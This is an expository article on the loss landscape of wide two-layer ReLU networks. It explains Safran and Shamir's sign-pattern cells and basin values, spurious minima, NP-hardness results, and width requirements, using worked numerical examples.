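# Do wide two-layer ReLU networks start in a basin that contains a global minimum? Random initialisation, sign patterns and the width required

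## Two-layer ReLU networks, sign patterns and basins

A two-layer ReLU network is among the simplest neural networks. Its first layer consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. This operation, max(0, z), is called ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". The second layer computes a single output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' results. Training the network means adjusting the weights in both layers until the outputs match the labels in a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

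Gradient descent on a wide network, one with many neurons, often drives the error to zero, though there is no general reason to expect this. The error is not a bowl-shaped function of the weights, and finding the best weights is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on every training set. Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, sought part of the explanation in the geometry around the starting point. The space of possible weights divides into finitely many regions in which the error behaves simply, and a random start lands in one of them. Under certain conditions on the data, a wide network is very likely to start in a region that contains a very good solution.

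### The network and its loss

Let each input x be a list of d numbers. Neuron i has a weight vector wᵢ, also of d numbers, and an output weight vᵢ. A network of width m, meaning m neurons, computes

N(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + v₂ max(0, w₂·x) + … + vₘ max(0, wₘ·x),

where wᵢ·x is the dot product. A neuron is active on x when wᵢ·x is positive, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each dot product. Appending a coordinate that always equals 1 to every input has the same effect, so the formula above covers that case too.

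The training set holds n examples, each an input xₜ with a label yₜ. The loss is the average error over them:

L(W, v) = (1/n) × the sum over t of ℓ(N(xₜ), yₜ).

W stands for all the vectors wᵢ together, and ℓ penalises the gap between prediction and label, for instance by squaring it. Safran and Shamir assume only that ℓ is convex in the prediction. A function is convex when the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum.

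The loss is convex in the predictions but not in the weights, because the predictions are not a linear function of the weights. With one neuron and one example, x = 1 and y = 1, the weights w = 2, v = ½ give the right answer, and so do w = ½, v = 2. Halfway between them, at w = v = 1.25, the prediction is about 1.56 and the squared error about 0.32. The error rises between the two solutions because the prediction depends on the product of the weights. The kink in max(0, z) causes a separate problem. With v fixed at 1, the loss is 1 for every negative w and falls to 0 at w = 1. The slope at w = −1 is zero, so gradient descent from there never moves.

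That point is a bad local minimum, meaning that no small change of the weights lowers the loss, but lower values exist elsewhere. Many papers call such points spurious. Adding neurons does not always remove them. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs one that persists at every width from three neurons up, with all output weights positive. The useful question for a wide network is therefore how often a random start leads to such a point.

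### What a random start looks like

Safran and Shamir assume that each neuron's initial weight vector is nonzero and drawn independently of the others from a spherically symmetric distribution, one that favours no direction. Gaussian weights of any scale satisfy these assumptions, as do weights drawn uniformly from a sphere.

Under such a distribution, w and −w are equally likely. For any fixed non-zero input, exactly one of them makes the neuron active (apart from ties, which have probability zero), so a neuron is active on a given example with probability 1/2. Each output weight vᵢ is likewise positive with probability 1/2, independently of the other output weights and of wᵢ. A neuron therefore has probability 1/4 of both being active on a given example and having the output sign required by that example's label.

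A neuron's activities on two different examples are generally dependent, because the same weight vector determines both. If the inputs make an angle of θ degrees, the neuron is active on both with probability (180 − θ)/360. This probability is 1/4 for perpendicular inputs, close to 1/2 for nearly parallel ones and close to 0 for nearly opposite ones.

The signs of the output weights matter a good deal in small networks. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, trained two neurons to reproduce a linear function a·x. The obvious solution is max(0, a·x) − max(0, −a·x), which needs one positive and one negative output weight. If both weights have the same sign, the network's predictions can never change sign, while a·x does. In their experiments, training got stuck only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. With m neurons,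 the chance that all the signs agree is 2/2ᵐ, or 1 in 512 for ten neurons. Some theorists rule this case out. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), for example, in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, fix the signs in advance and include at least one neuron of each sign, so that the network can fit arbitrary labels.

### Sign patterns and cells

Take two examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot product with the first is just the neuron's first weight, and with the second its second weight, so a neuron can respond in four ways:

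| Signs of the neuron's two weights | On input (1, 0) | On input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | active | active |
| +, − | active | inactive |
| −, + | inactive | active |
| −, − | inactive | inactive |

A sign pattern is a table like this for the whole network, showing whether each neuron is active on each example. Where a result depends on the output weights, the pattern also includes their signs. All settings of the weights that share a sign pattern form a cell, which some papers call an activation region. Two neurons on these two examples have 4 × 4 = 16 activity patterns and 4 combinations of output signs, which gives 64 cells. Because the inputs are perpendicular, a random start is equally likely to fall in any of them.

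Adding a third input, (1, 1), makes some sign patterns impossible because it is the sum of the other two. A neuron active on both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also be active on (1, 1), and a neuron inactive on both must be inactive on it. This rules out two of the eight conceivable patterns and leaves six, the same count that *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Models* (2022) gives for three examples in two dimensions. In the plane of weights, the six patterns are wedges around the origin, two of 90 degrees and four of 45. A random neuron lands in each wedge with probability proportional to its angle, so a share of the cells is not the same as the probability of starting in them.

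A general formula exists for inputs in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Random continuous data satisfy this with probability 1. As Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, state it, the number of non-empty cells, not counting output signs, is

(2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)])ᵐ,

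where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The expression in the outer brackets counts the patterns of one neuron. The power m appears because the pattern of one neuron places no restriction on the others.

Each example x defines a flat boundary in the space of one neuron's weight vectors, the set where w·x = 0, and each region between these boundaries corresponds to one pattern. With nine examples in three dimensions there are 2 × (1 + 8 + 28) = 74 regions. A tenth example adds a plane through the origin. The nine older planes meet it in nine lines, which divide it into 18 sectors, and each sector splits one old region in two. So n = 10 and d = 3 give 74 + 18 = 92 patterns, out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label ten examples active or inactive. The formula gives the same count, 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92.

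When n is at most d, every pattern occurs, so one neuron has 2ⁿ of them. When d stays fixed and n grows, the number per neuron grows only polynomially, roughly as n to the power d − 1. Raising that number to the power m still gives an enormous total. Ten neurons on those ten examples have about 4 × 10¹⁹ cells before counting output signs, so searching all of them is infeasible even for a problem this small. *A Combinatorial Perspective on the Optimization of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Matena and Raffel, 2022) holds the output weights fixed and describes training as a combinatorial search over sign patterns, with an easy convex problem inside each one. Random initialisation picks the pattern where this search starts.

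### Basins and basin values

Inside a cell, the ReLU terms have no kinks, because each max(0, wᵢ·xₜ) is either zero throughout or equal to wᵢ·xₜ throughout. The loss is still not convex when both layers vary, because the products vᵢwᵢ remain, but the remaining non-convexity is mild. Safran and Shamir describe it using a basin, which is a closed, convex set B of weights that meets two conditions.

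- For every number α, the points of B with loss at most α form a connected set (such a set is a sublevel set).
- Every local minimum of the loss restricted to B is a global minimum on B.

The basin value, Bas(B), is the lowest loss in the basin B. Safran and Shamir prove that each cell together with its boundary is a basin. With probability 1, a random starting point lies strictly inside exactly one of these basins, so we can refer to the starting point's basin value.

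The basin value varies across the 64 cells above when the input (1, 0) has label 1, the input (0, 1) has label −1, and the loss is squared error. To fit the positive label, a cell needs a neuron with positive output weight that is active on (1, 0). To fit the negative label, it needs a neuron with negative output weight that is active on (0, 1). Eight cells have both and a basin value of 0. Another 40 have only one, and their value is 1/2. The remaining 16 have neither, so the best they can do is predict zero on both inputs, which gives a value of 1. A random start with two neurons therefore has a one in eight chance of landing in a cell with a perfect solution.

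Safran and Shamir's "basin" differs from a basin of attraction in dynamical systems, which is the set of starting points from which a process ends up at a given place. Their definition doesn't involve a process. The lowest point of a cell may lie on its boundary, with lower values of the loss just across it, and gradient descent may leave the cell where it began.

### Two questions to keep apart

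Knowing how likely the starting cell is to contain a low minimum does not settle whether gradient descent reaches a global minimum, which depends on the path it takes. Safran and Shamir say this explicitly, noting that descent may drift into a different basin, but they take a good starting basin as a sign that the problem is easier to optimise.

Descent can fail from a good cell even with one neuron. With its output weight fixed at 1 and weight vector (4, 5), a neuron exactly fits two examples, the input (1, 0) with label 4 and the input (−1, 1) with label 1. If the weight vector starts at (0.1, 0.2), the neuron is active on both examples, as it is at (4, 5), so the starting cell has basin value 0. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, reducing the much larger error on the first example increases the first weight so quickly that the dot product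 with (−1, 1) falls from 0.1 to below zero. From then on, the neuron is inactive on the second example, which contributes nothing to the gradient. The weights settle near (4, 0.25), a bad local minimum with a loss of 1/2.

Width alone does not ensure that descent reaches a global minimum, even when the starting cell contains one. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) gives three examples in the plane that two neurons can fit, and proves that gradient flow from sufficiently small initial weights ends at a positive loss whatever the width. On such data, a very wide network with random directions and output signs almost certainly starts in a cell with basin value 0, because some of its neurons will share the activity and output signs of the two that fit, and the cell's boundary includes the point where those neurons fit the data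 and all the others are zero.

Training can still succeed from a bad starting cell. In the single example with x = 1 and y = 1, suppose training starts at w = 1, v = −0.1. Every point in that cell has a loss of at least 1, because the prediction there is never positive. Gradient flow nevertheless raises v through zero, enters the neighbouring cell and fits the example exactly. Matena and Raffel saw something similar on a larger scale. They took 72 random examples in eight dimensions, labelled by a random network of eight neurons, and compared ordinary gradient descent with the best solution inside one randomly chosen cell. The best solution in the random cell fitted well only when the network was at least about four times as wide as the one that labelled the data. Gradient descent tended to find reasonably good solutions in narrower networks, where the best solution in the random cell was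 still poor.

### Two meanings of "overparameterised"

An overparameterised network is larger than its task needs, and researchers measure that need in two ways. Karhadkar and colleagues measure it by the number of examples. Their condition for two-layer networks includes having at least as many first-layer weights as examples, md ≥ n. This measure makes sense when the labels are arbitrary, because the network then has n equations to satisfy. Matena and Raffel note that, by this count, fitting arbitrary labels takes at least n/(d+1) neurons when each has d weights and a bias.

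Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, measure overparameterisation relative to another network. In their teacher–student setting, a fixed teacher network of k neurons produces the labels, and a student network of width m trains to match it. The student is overparameterised when m exceeds k, even by one neuron. The loss is an average over Gaussian inputs, so there is no finite number of training examples n to compare the network's size with.

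Measuring overparameterisation against the teacher's width and against the number of training examples can give very different results. A student of 16 neurons, each with eight weights and a bias, has 144 first-layer parameters. If the teacher has eight neurons, the student is twice as wide as necessary, however many training examples there are. But relative to the number of examples, it is overparameterised with 72 and far too small with 7,200.

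## 1988–2015: many bad minima with one neuron, an easy perfect fit with as many neurons as examples

Until 2015, theory explained training best for very small and very wide networks. Researchers had proved that training very small networks is hard in the worst case, and that the loss of even a single neuron can have an enormous number of bad local minima. For networks with at least as many neurons as training examples, a short linear algebra argument showed that a perfect fit is easy to find. These results explained little about the widths in between.

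### Hardness in the worst case

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. All three are threshold neurons, which output one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold. The problem is to decide, given a list of binary inputs labelled positive or negative, whether any weights classify every example correctly. Blum and Rivest proved that this problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also solve the travelling salesman problem and many others for which no efficient method is known.

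Their proof turns a known hard puzzle into a training set. Given a set of elements and some groups of them, the puzzle is to split the elements into two parts so that no group lies wholly inside either part. With elements 1, 2 and 3 and groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the negative examples are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), one per element. The positive examples are the origin and one point per group, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

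Each hidden neuron defines a plane in this space. Suppose the network outputs "positive" only where both hidden neurons do. Then each negative point must lie across at least one plane from the origin, and assigning each element to such a plane splits the elements into two parts. If one part contained a whole group, the sum of that group's points would also lie across the plane, but that sum is a positive example. Correct weights therefore give a valid split, such as {1, 3} and {2}, and any valid split gives correct weights. Six extra examples in three extra dimensions rule out other ways of combining the hidden neurons.

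This result concerns the hardest training sets for a fixed network. Blum and Rivest left open whether a different network could make the same examples easy to train on, but they gave one case where it does. If the output neuron computes an exclusive-or of the two hidden neurons, training can again be NP-complete. But a single neuron that receives the original inputs and all products of pairs of inputs can classify any training set that such a network can, and linear programming finds its weights efficiently.

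This hardness extends to ReLU networks. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) note in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* that max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) equals 0 when z is at most 0 and 1 when z is at least 1, so two ReLU neurons can imitate one threshold neuron on binary inputs. They use this to carry over a stronger kind of result, in which a small network generated the labels and the learner may use any predictor, including a much larger network. Under a standard type of complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee good predictions on new examples, even if the number of neurons in the generating network grows very slowly with d. Abrahamsen and colleagues later showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that fitting the training set itself is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real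 solution, which is probably harder than anything in NP.

### One neuron, exponentially many minima

We can infer little from hardness results about the shape of the loss or where a descent method would get stuck. In 1989, Sontag and Sussmann's *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* gave an example of a bad local minimum in a network with four weights, a threshold and no hidden layer, using 125 binary examples. A few years later, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth's *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* showed how quickly the number of such minima can grow.

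Their main case is one neuron with squared loss and the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is almost flat far from zero. With one weight and one example, the error has a minimum at some w and levels off when w is large. A second example with a much bigger input has its minimum very close to w = 0, where the first example's error hardly varies. The second example's error is nearly flat around the first minimum, so the sum of the two errors has both minima.

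Auer and colleagues illustrate this with the input 10 labelled 0.55 and the input 0.7 labelled 0.25. The summed squared error has a minimum of about 0.06 near w = 0.01 and a bad one of about 0.30 near w = −1.6. Adding more examples in the same way gives n minima from n examples. The construction extends to d weights, where d divides n, by putting n/d of the examples on each coordinate axis. The error is then a sum of d separate functions, one per weight. Choosing one minimum from each function gives a minimum of the sum, so there are (n/d)ᵈ in total. For example, ten examples in two dimensions give 25 minima.

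This construction requires data that no weight vector fits exactly, because a logistic neuron has no bad local minima when an exact fit exists. Replacing the squared loss with the cross-entropy loss (the "entropic" loss in the paper) also removes the bad minima, because it makes the one-neuron problem convex. Auer and colleagues acknowledged that it was an open question whether any natural data set produces exponentially many minima.

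### The ReLU version

The logistic argument needs an error that stays bounded, and with ReLU it does not. Safran and Shamir found a version that works anyway, for any symmetric convex loss that is zero only when the prediction is exact. With squared loss, it takes one weight w, an output weight fixed at 1, and two examples: the input 1/2 with label √(2ε), and the input −1 with label 1. Here ε is a small positive number. The loss is

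L(w) = ½ [(max(0, w/2) − √(2ε))² + (max(0, −w) − 1)²].

When w is negative, the neuron is inactive on the first example, which contributes a constant ε to the loss. The neuron fits the second example exactly at w = −1, so the loss there is ε. When w is positive, the neuron is inactive on the second example, which contributes a constant 1/2. The neuron fits the first example exactly at w = 2√(2ε), so the loss there is 1/2. Between these minima, at w = 0, the loss is 1/2 + ε. If ε = 0.01, the good minimum has a loss of 0.01, the bad one is at w ≈ 0.28 with a loss of 0.5, and the loss at w = 0 is only 0.51.

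Even that low ridge traps gradient flow. The slope pushes w away from zero on both sides, so a weight that starts positive stays positive. In this example the starting cell decides where descent ends up, which is not true in general. The bad minimum also depends on the network not quite being able to fit the data. At ε = 0 the ridge disappears, and a positive weight can descend to zero and cross it.

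Now copy the pair of examples onto each of d coordinates, giving 2d examples that each have a single nonzero entry. The loss becomes the average of d copies of L, one for each weight. Every weight has two minima to choose from, so there are 2ᵈ in all and only one of them is global. A start with b positive weights lies in a cell with basin value

(b/d) × 1/2 + (1 − b/d) × ε.

Under a spherically symmetric distribution, the signs of the weights behave like d fair coin flips, so b is usually close to d/2 and the basin value close to 1/4. The basin value is 1/8 or less only if at most a quarter of the weights are positive. By Chernoff's bound, which limits how likely a count of coin flips is to fall far from its mean, this happens with probability at most e^(−d/16), or about 7 × 10⁻²⁸ for d = 1,000. One neuron can nevertheless achieve a loss of ε on the same data.

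The exponential number of minima is a problem here because almost every random start is in a cell whose best point is far from optimal, and restarting a few million times would not help. However, the data are very artificial, and adding a modest number of neurons makes a good starting cell likely.

### As many neurons as examples

According to Karhadkar and colleagues, the idea that larger networks have a more favourable loss dates back to Poston and colleagues in 1991 and Gori and Tesi in 1992. Livni and colleagues give a short argument for the simplest form of this idea, which applies when the width m is at least the number of examples n.

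If the first-layer weights are chosen at random and then held fixed, each hidden neuron has a fixed output on each example. These outputs form a table Z with a row for each of the m neurons and a column for each of the n examples, whose entry in row i and column t is max(0, wᵢ·xₜ). The network's predictions are combinations of the rows of Z, with the output weights as coefficients. If Z has rank n, meaning that its n columns are linearly independent, then some choice of output weights produces any given labels. Those weights solve a linear system, and since the loss is convex in the output weights, descent on that layer alone cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum.

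In the earlier example, the input (1, 0) has label 1 and the input (0, 1) has label −1. If two neurons have weight vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3), they output 2 and 1 on the first input, and 1 and 3 on the second. To fit both labels, the output weights must satisfy 2v₁ + v₂ = 1 and v₁ + 3v₂ = −1. The solution is v₁ = 0.8 and v₂ = −0.6, which gives zero loss.

If both output weights started positive, this solution lies outside the starting cell, whose basin value is 1/2. The argument relies on a downhill path along which output weights can change sign, so it does not show that the starting cell contains a global minimum. It also does not describe ordinary training, in which the first layer changes too.

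Livni and colleagues consider rank n a reasonable assumption for a random first layer, since the neurons are nonlinear. With sigmoid neurons, n of them are generically enough. With ReLU, n neurons may not be enough, because a neuron may be inactive on every example, or several may be active on only the same one. For the two inputs above, two random neurons give a table of rank 2 with probability 7/16. With ten neurons, the chance of failure falls to about 0.2%. More generally, if no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin, rank n becomes almost certain as the width grows. This is because each example puts a kink in a different place in the space of a neuron's weights, so no fixed combination of the columns can cancel for every possible neuron.

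### Are there really no bad minima?

At any point where Z has rank n, the loss can fall unless it is already at its global minimum. A well-known theorem from the 1990s made the stronger claim that, for sigmoid neurons and squared loss, every local minimum is global once m reaches n. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) disproved this in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*. They were trying to extend the theorem and proved versions for one and two examples, but the proof failed at three examples and three neurons, which led them to counterexamples at every width from two neurons up. For sigmoid networks with one-dimensional inputs and at least five examples, bad local minima exist even when m is at least n, and small changes to the labels do not always remove them.

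The error lay in the points where Z has lower rank. With ReLU these are easy to find, because networks of any width have a flat region like the one where a single inactive neuron gets stuck. If the neurons have biases, sufficiently negative ones make every neuron inactive on every training example.

Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, proved a weaker result. When m is at least n, and for any continuous activation function, no bad minimum is enclosed on all sides by higher loss. (They call such an enclosed region a basin, but Safran and Shamir use the word differently.) The silent ReLU network is a bad minimum of the kind this result still allows. Its output weights can all move to zero without changing any prediction. The first-layer weights can then move anywhere, still without changing a prediction, until Z has rank n, and from there fitting the output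 layer lowers the loss to its minimum. Gradient descent will not follow this path, because the gradient on the plateau is zero.

Width n is a threshold for this property. Li and colleagues show that, for any n distinct one-dimensional inputs, one can choose labels and a network of n − 1 neurons so that the loss has an enclosed bad minimum.

### Removing one neuron at a time

Haeffele and Vidal (2015), in *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They added a penalty on the size of the weights, such as ordinary weight decay, which is a multiple of ‖wᵢ‖² + vᵢ² summed over the neurons. The result depends on the penalty and the neuron's output scaling in the same way. Doubling both wᵢ and vᵢ multiplies both the penalty and the output by four.

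Their first theorem is that a local minimum in which some neuron has all its weights equal to zero is a global minimum. That neuron's weights can move away from zero in any direction. If no small move lowers the objective, then adding a neuron of any kind wouldn't lower it, and because the loss is convex in the predictions, no combination of neurons could achieve a lower objective.

The proof of the second theorem shows how to create a spare neuron when there isn't one. Each neuron contributes a list of n numbers to the predictions, one per example. With more than n neurons, these lists must be linearly dependent, so some neurons can grow and others shrink without changing the predictions. At a local minimum, this doesn't change the total penalty either. Continuing the process shrinks one neuron to zero. The network is then either at a global minimum or at a point from which it can descend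 further. Repeating these steps leads from any start to a global minimum without the objective ever rising.

Haeffele and Vidal warn that the result can be hard to apply. Many practical algorithms guarantee only that they reach a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and checking whether such a point is a local minimum can be difficult. For example, the all-zero network is a critical point, so gradient descent stays there, but it is usually not a local minimum unless the penalty is large.

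### The cost, and the widths in between

Both arguments need about one neuron per example. For a million examples with 1,000 inputs each, that means about a million neurons and a billion first-layer weights. Fitting arbitrary labels requires only about n/(d + 1) neurons, roughly d times fewer. Livni and colleagues say that networks this large "will overfit in any reasonable scenario". The random-layer argument works equally well if the labels are pure noise, so it doesn't show that the network will predict well on new examples. It therefore doesn't conflict with their hardness result, which concerns those predictions.

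Li and colleagues consider the requirement closer to practice. They point out that the widest layers of the image networks VGG and Inception have 3 million and 1.3 million neurons, more than the roughly 1.2 million training images in ImageNet. But the theorems concern fully connected networks, and these are deep convolutional networks whose widest layer is not the last.

Experiments on two-layer networks showed a benefit of width that the counting argument does not explain. Livni and colleagues drew random inputs in 150 dimensions and labelled them with a random ReLU network of 60 hidden neurons. They trained new networks of 60, 120, 240 and 480 neurons on this data using stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. The wider networks converged much faster. There were thousands of examples, so all four widths were far below n, and the rank argument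 gives no reason to prefer 120 neurons to 60. The one-neuron construction does not explain the result either, because it shows how badly a random start can go but not how quickly the risk falls as neurons are added.

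## 2015: dividing the weights into basins by sign pattern

Safran and Shamir wanted to explain why width helps networks with far fewer neurons than examples, so they looked for properties of the loss that hold at any width. Two lemmas in their 2015 paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2016, describe the cell where training starts. A theorem in the same paper, which covers networks of any depth, describes downhill paths that may leave that cell.

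### Why each cell is a basin

Inside a cell the loss is not convex in the weights, but it is convex in the products zᵢ = vᵢwᵢ. The same neurons are active on example xₜ throughout the cell, so the prediction is

N(xₜ) = the sum of zᵢ·xₜ over the neurons active on xₜ.

This is linear in the z's, and a convex loss applied to a linear function is convex. In the one-neuron example with input 1 and label 1, the loss rose between two solutions, w = 2, v = ½ and w = ½, v = 2. Both have z = 1, so they are the same point in terms of z, and the rise disappears.

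The sign conditions that define the cell are also linear in z. If neuron i has a positive output weight and is active on xₜ, then zᵢ·xₜ ≥ 0. Making the output weight negative or the neuron inactive reverses the inequality. Finding a basin value is therefore a convex problem with mn linear constraints, which standard methods solve efficiently.

Training moves the weights and not the products, so Safran and Shamir use rescaling to get from z back to the weights. Doubling wᵢ and halving vᵢ leaves zᵢ and all the predictions unchanged, and no sign flips. For example, a neuron can move continuously from wᵢ = (4, 2) and vᵢ = −½ to wᵢ = (2, 1) and vᵢ = −1 while zᵢ stays at (−2, −1). Any point of the cell can move like this, at constant loss, to a point whose output weights are all 1 or −1. A neuron with vᵢ = 0 contributes nothing, so its wᵢ can first shrink to zero, and vᵢ can then move to 1 or −1.

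Take two points of the cell that each have a loss of at most α, and rescale both in this way. Output signs agree throughout a cell, so the two output layers are now identical and only the first layers differ. The straight line between the rescaled points is straight in z, so by convexity the loss on it never exceeds α. The line stays in the cell because the cell is convex. Every sublevel set is therefore connected, which is the first condition for a basin. In particular, when α is the basin value, the lowest points of a cell form one connected set.

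The second condition is that any local minimum in the cell has the lowest loss in the cell. Suppose that a point in the cell has no zero output weights and that another point in the cell has a lower loss. The loss falls as z moves in a straight line from the first point towards the second. Keeping each vᵢ fixed and setting wᵢ = zᵢ/vᵢ turns this line into a continuous path through the weights that stays in the cell. Points arbitrarily close to the first point therefore have lower loss, so the first point is not a local minimum.

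### When an output weight is zero

The division by vᵢ is impossible when vᵢ = 0, and Safran and Shamir's proof has a gap in this case. They mix the output weights of the two points instead of holding them fixed. If vᵢ is zero at the supposed minimum and nonzero at the other point, wᵢ jumps to its value at the other point as soon as the path leaves the supposed minimum, so the path is not continuous.

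The second condition can fail at such points. For example, if the input (1, 0) has label −1 and the input (0, 1) has label 1, a single neuron with w = (2, 1) and v = 0 predicts zero on both, for a squared loss of 1. In the closed cell where the neuron is active on both inputs and v is at least zero, raising v slightly moves the first prediction away from its label twice as fast as it moves the second towards its label. So no small change within the cell lowers the loss, but the cell also contains the point w = (0, 1), v = 1, where the loss is 1/2.

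One of the ICML reviewers of Safran and Shamir asked why the definition of a basin needs the condition on local minima. This example shows that the condition excludes plateaus, which can exist even when the sublevel sets are connected. While v is zero, w can turn from (2, 1) to (1, 2) without changing the loss, and raising v from there lowers the loss. The sublevel sets are connected, but small steps on the plateau make no progress.

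The gap barely affects the rest of the paper. A random start has no zero output weights, and the later bounds on width depend only on the lowest loss in a cell. The point in the example is also not a local minimum of the whole loss, since making v slightly negative lowers the loss. He, Wang and Tao (2020), in *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks*, avoid the problem by defining cells only by the neurons' activities, so output weights can take either sign. They prove that every local minimum strictly inside such a cell is global for that cell, and treat zero output weights as a separate case. Karhadkar and colleagues restrict one of their guarantees to points where all the output weights are nonzero.

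Researchers still divide the weights in this way. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) derives the division from a more familiar one, which fixes the weights and divides the inputs into regions by which neurons they activate.

### The lowest point may be on the boundary

Descent would not necessarily stop at a cell's lowest point. In one simple case, a neuron with its output weight fixed at 1 must fit three examples, with inputs (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) and labels 0, 0 and 1. It fits all three exactly at w = (−2, 1), where the dot products are −1, 0 and 1.

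Suppose training starts in the cell where the neuron is active on all three inputs. The predictions then lie on a straight line and cannot be negative. The best such line has w = (−0.4, 0.4) and predicts 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so the basin value is (0.16 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.067. This w is on the cell's boundary because its dot product with the first input is zero.

The gradient at that point is not zero. The errors on the second and third examples push the weights further in the direction that makes the neuron inactive on the first. Under gradient flow, the weights cross the boundary into the next cell and go on to fit all three examples exactly. The basin value here is the lowest loss available without changing the sign pattern, and training reaches a lower loss because it changes the pattern.

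### Extra neurons never raise the basin value

For any starting point of a network of width m, any k of its neurons form a smaller network of width k with its own starting cell and basin value. Safran and Shamir's second lemma states that the basin value of the whole network is at most that of the smaller network.

To prove this, we put the k chosen neurons at the lowest-loss point of their own cell and set all the weights of the other m − k neurons to zero. The full network then makes the same predictions as the k neurons alone, so it has the same loss. Shrinking a neuron's weights towards zero never changes a sign, so zero lies on the boundary of every cell, and this point belongs to the full network's closed starting cell. The full network's basin value is therefore at most this loss.

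In the earlier data, (1, 0) has label 1 and (0, 1) has label −1. A network with one neuron that is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight can fit the first label, but its output on the second input cannot go below 0, so the basin value is 1/2. Adding a neuron with the same activity and a negative output weight lowers the basin value to 0, for example with w = (1, 0), v = 1 for the first neuron and w = (0, 1), v = −1 for the second. A third neuron, whatever its signs, leaves the value at 0.

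A wider network's global minimum is no higher than a narrower one's, since the extra neurons can be set to zero. The lemma shows that the same is true of the minimum within the cell where a particular random start falls, for any training set and any convex loss. The initial loss, however, can rise with width, because a new random neuron can easily make the initial predictions worse.

In a wide network, it is therefore enough for a small group of neurons to start with suitable signs. The other neurons can have any signs, because they can shrink to zero within the cell. The lemma does not give the probability that such a group exists, which Safran and Shamir estimate separately for different kinds of data.

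### A strictly decreasing path, at any depth

Safran and Shamir's theorem about paths, which does not use cells, applies to ReLU networks of any depth with a linear output layer, and to any loss that is convex in the predictions. If a continuous path through the weights ends at a lower loss than it starts, and two conditions hold, then another path joins the same two points and the loss strictly decreases along it. This is true however much the loss rises along the first path.

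- The starting loss is higher than the loss of predicting zero on every example.
- At every point of the original path, multiplying the output weights by some positive number can raise the loss above its starting value.

With squared loss, the second condition holds if the network makes a nonzero prediction on at least one example at every point along the path. With the cross-entropy loss used for classification, it holds if the network misclassifies at least one example at every point. A path that ends with every example classified correctly fails this requirement, because scaling up correct scores only lowers the cross-entropy loss.

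The proof is easiest to follow for squared loss. Multiplying the output weights by c multiplies every prediction by c, so the loss is a quadratic function of c. At c = 0 it equals the loss of predicting zero, and it grows without limit as c increases. Each value above the zero-prediction loss therefore occurs at exactly one positive c. Safran and Shamir choose a target loss that falls steadily along the original path but stays above both the zero-prediction loss and the final loss. At each point they pick the c that gives the target loss. Because this c is unique, it varies continuously along the path. At the end of the path, they return the output weights to their intended size, which lowers the loss to its final value.

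On the data with labels 1 and −1, predicting zero gives a loss of 1. Suppose that a path takes the two predictions from (−1, 1) through (3, 3) to (1, −1):

| Point on the path | Original predictions | Original loss | c | Rescaled predictions | Rescaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1, 1) | 4 | 1 | (−1, 1) | 4 |
| Midway | (3, 3) | 10 | 1/3 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| End | (1, −1) | 0 | 2.1 | (2.1, −2.1) | 1.21 |

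The original loss rises from 4 to 10 before it falls, while the rescaled loss falls throughout. At the end, the predictions are 2.1 times too large, and lowering c to 1 reduces the loss from 1.21 to 0.

The midway point also shows why the starting loss must be higher than the loss from predicting zero. Scaling the predictions (3, 3) by c gives a loss of 1 + 9c², which is never below 1. If the starting loss were 0.9, the loss would have to rise above that to pass through this point, whatever the value of c.

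The condition about silence matters too. In the earlier one-weight example with ε = 0.01, the good minimum is at w = −1 and the bad one is at w ≈ 0.28. At a starting point of w = 4, the loss is about 2.2, compared with 0.51 for predicting zero. But any path from there to w = −1 passes first through the bad minimum, where the loss is 0.5, and then through w = 0, where the neuron is silent and the loss is 0.51, so the loss can't strictly decrease along the whole path. A second neuron can remove this obstacle by keeping some prediction nonzero while the first neuron's weight crosses zero.

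### How often the condition on the start holds

For a network whose last hidden layer has m neurons, Safran and Shamir prove that a random start is worse than predicting zero with probability at least

½ (1 − 2⁻ᵐ).

This is 1/4 for one neuron, 3/8 for two and just under 1/2 for ten. In a two-layer network, m is the width. The bound applies to squared loss and cross-entropy, and each of its two factors comes from a short argument.

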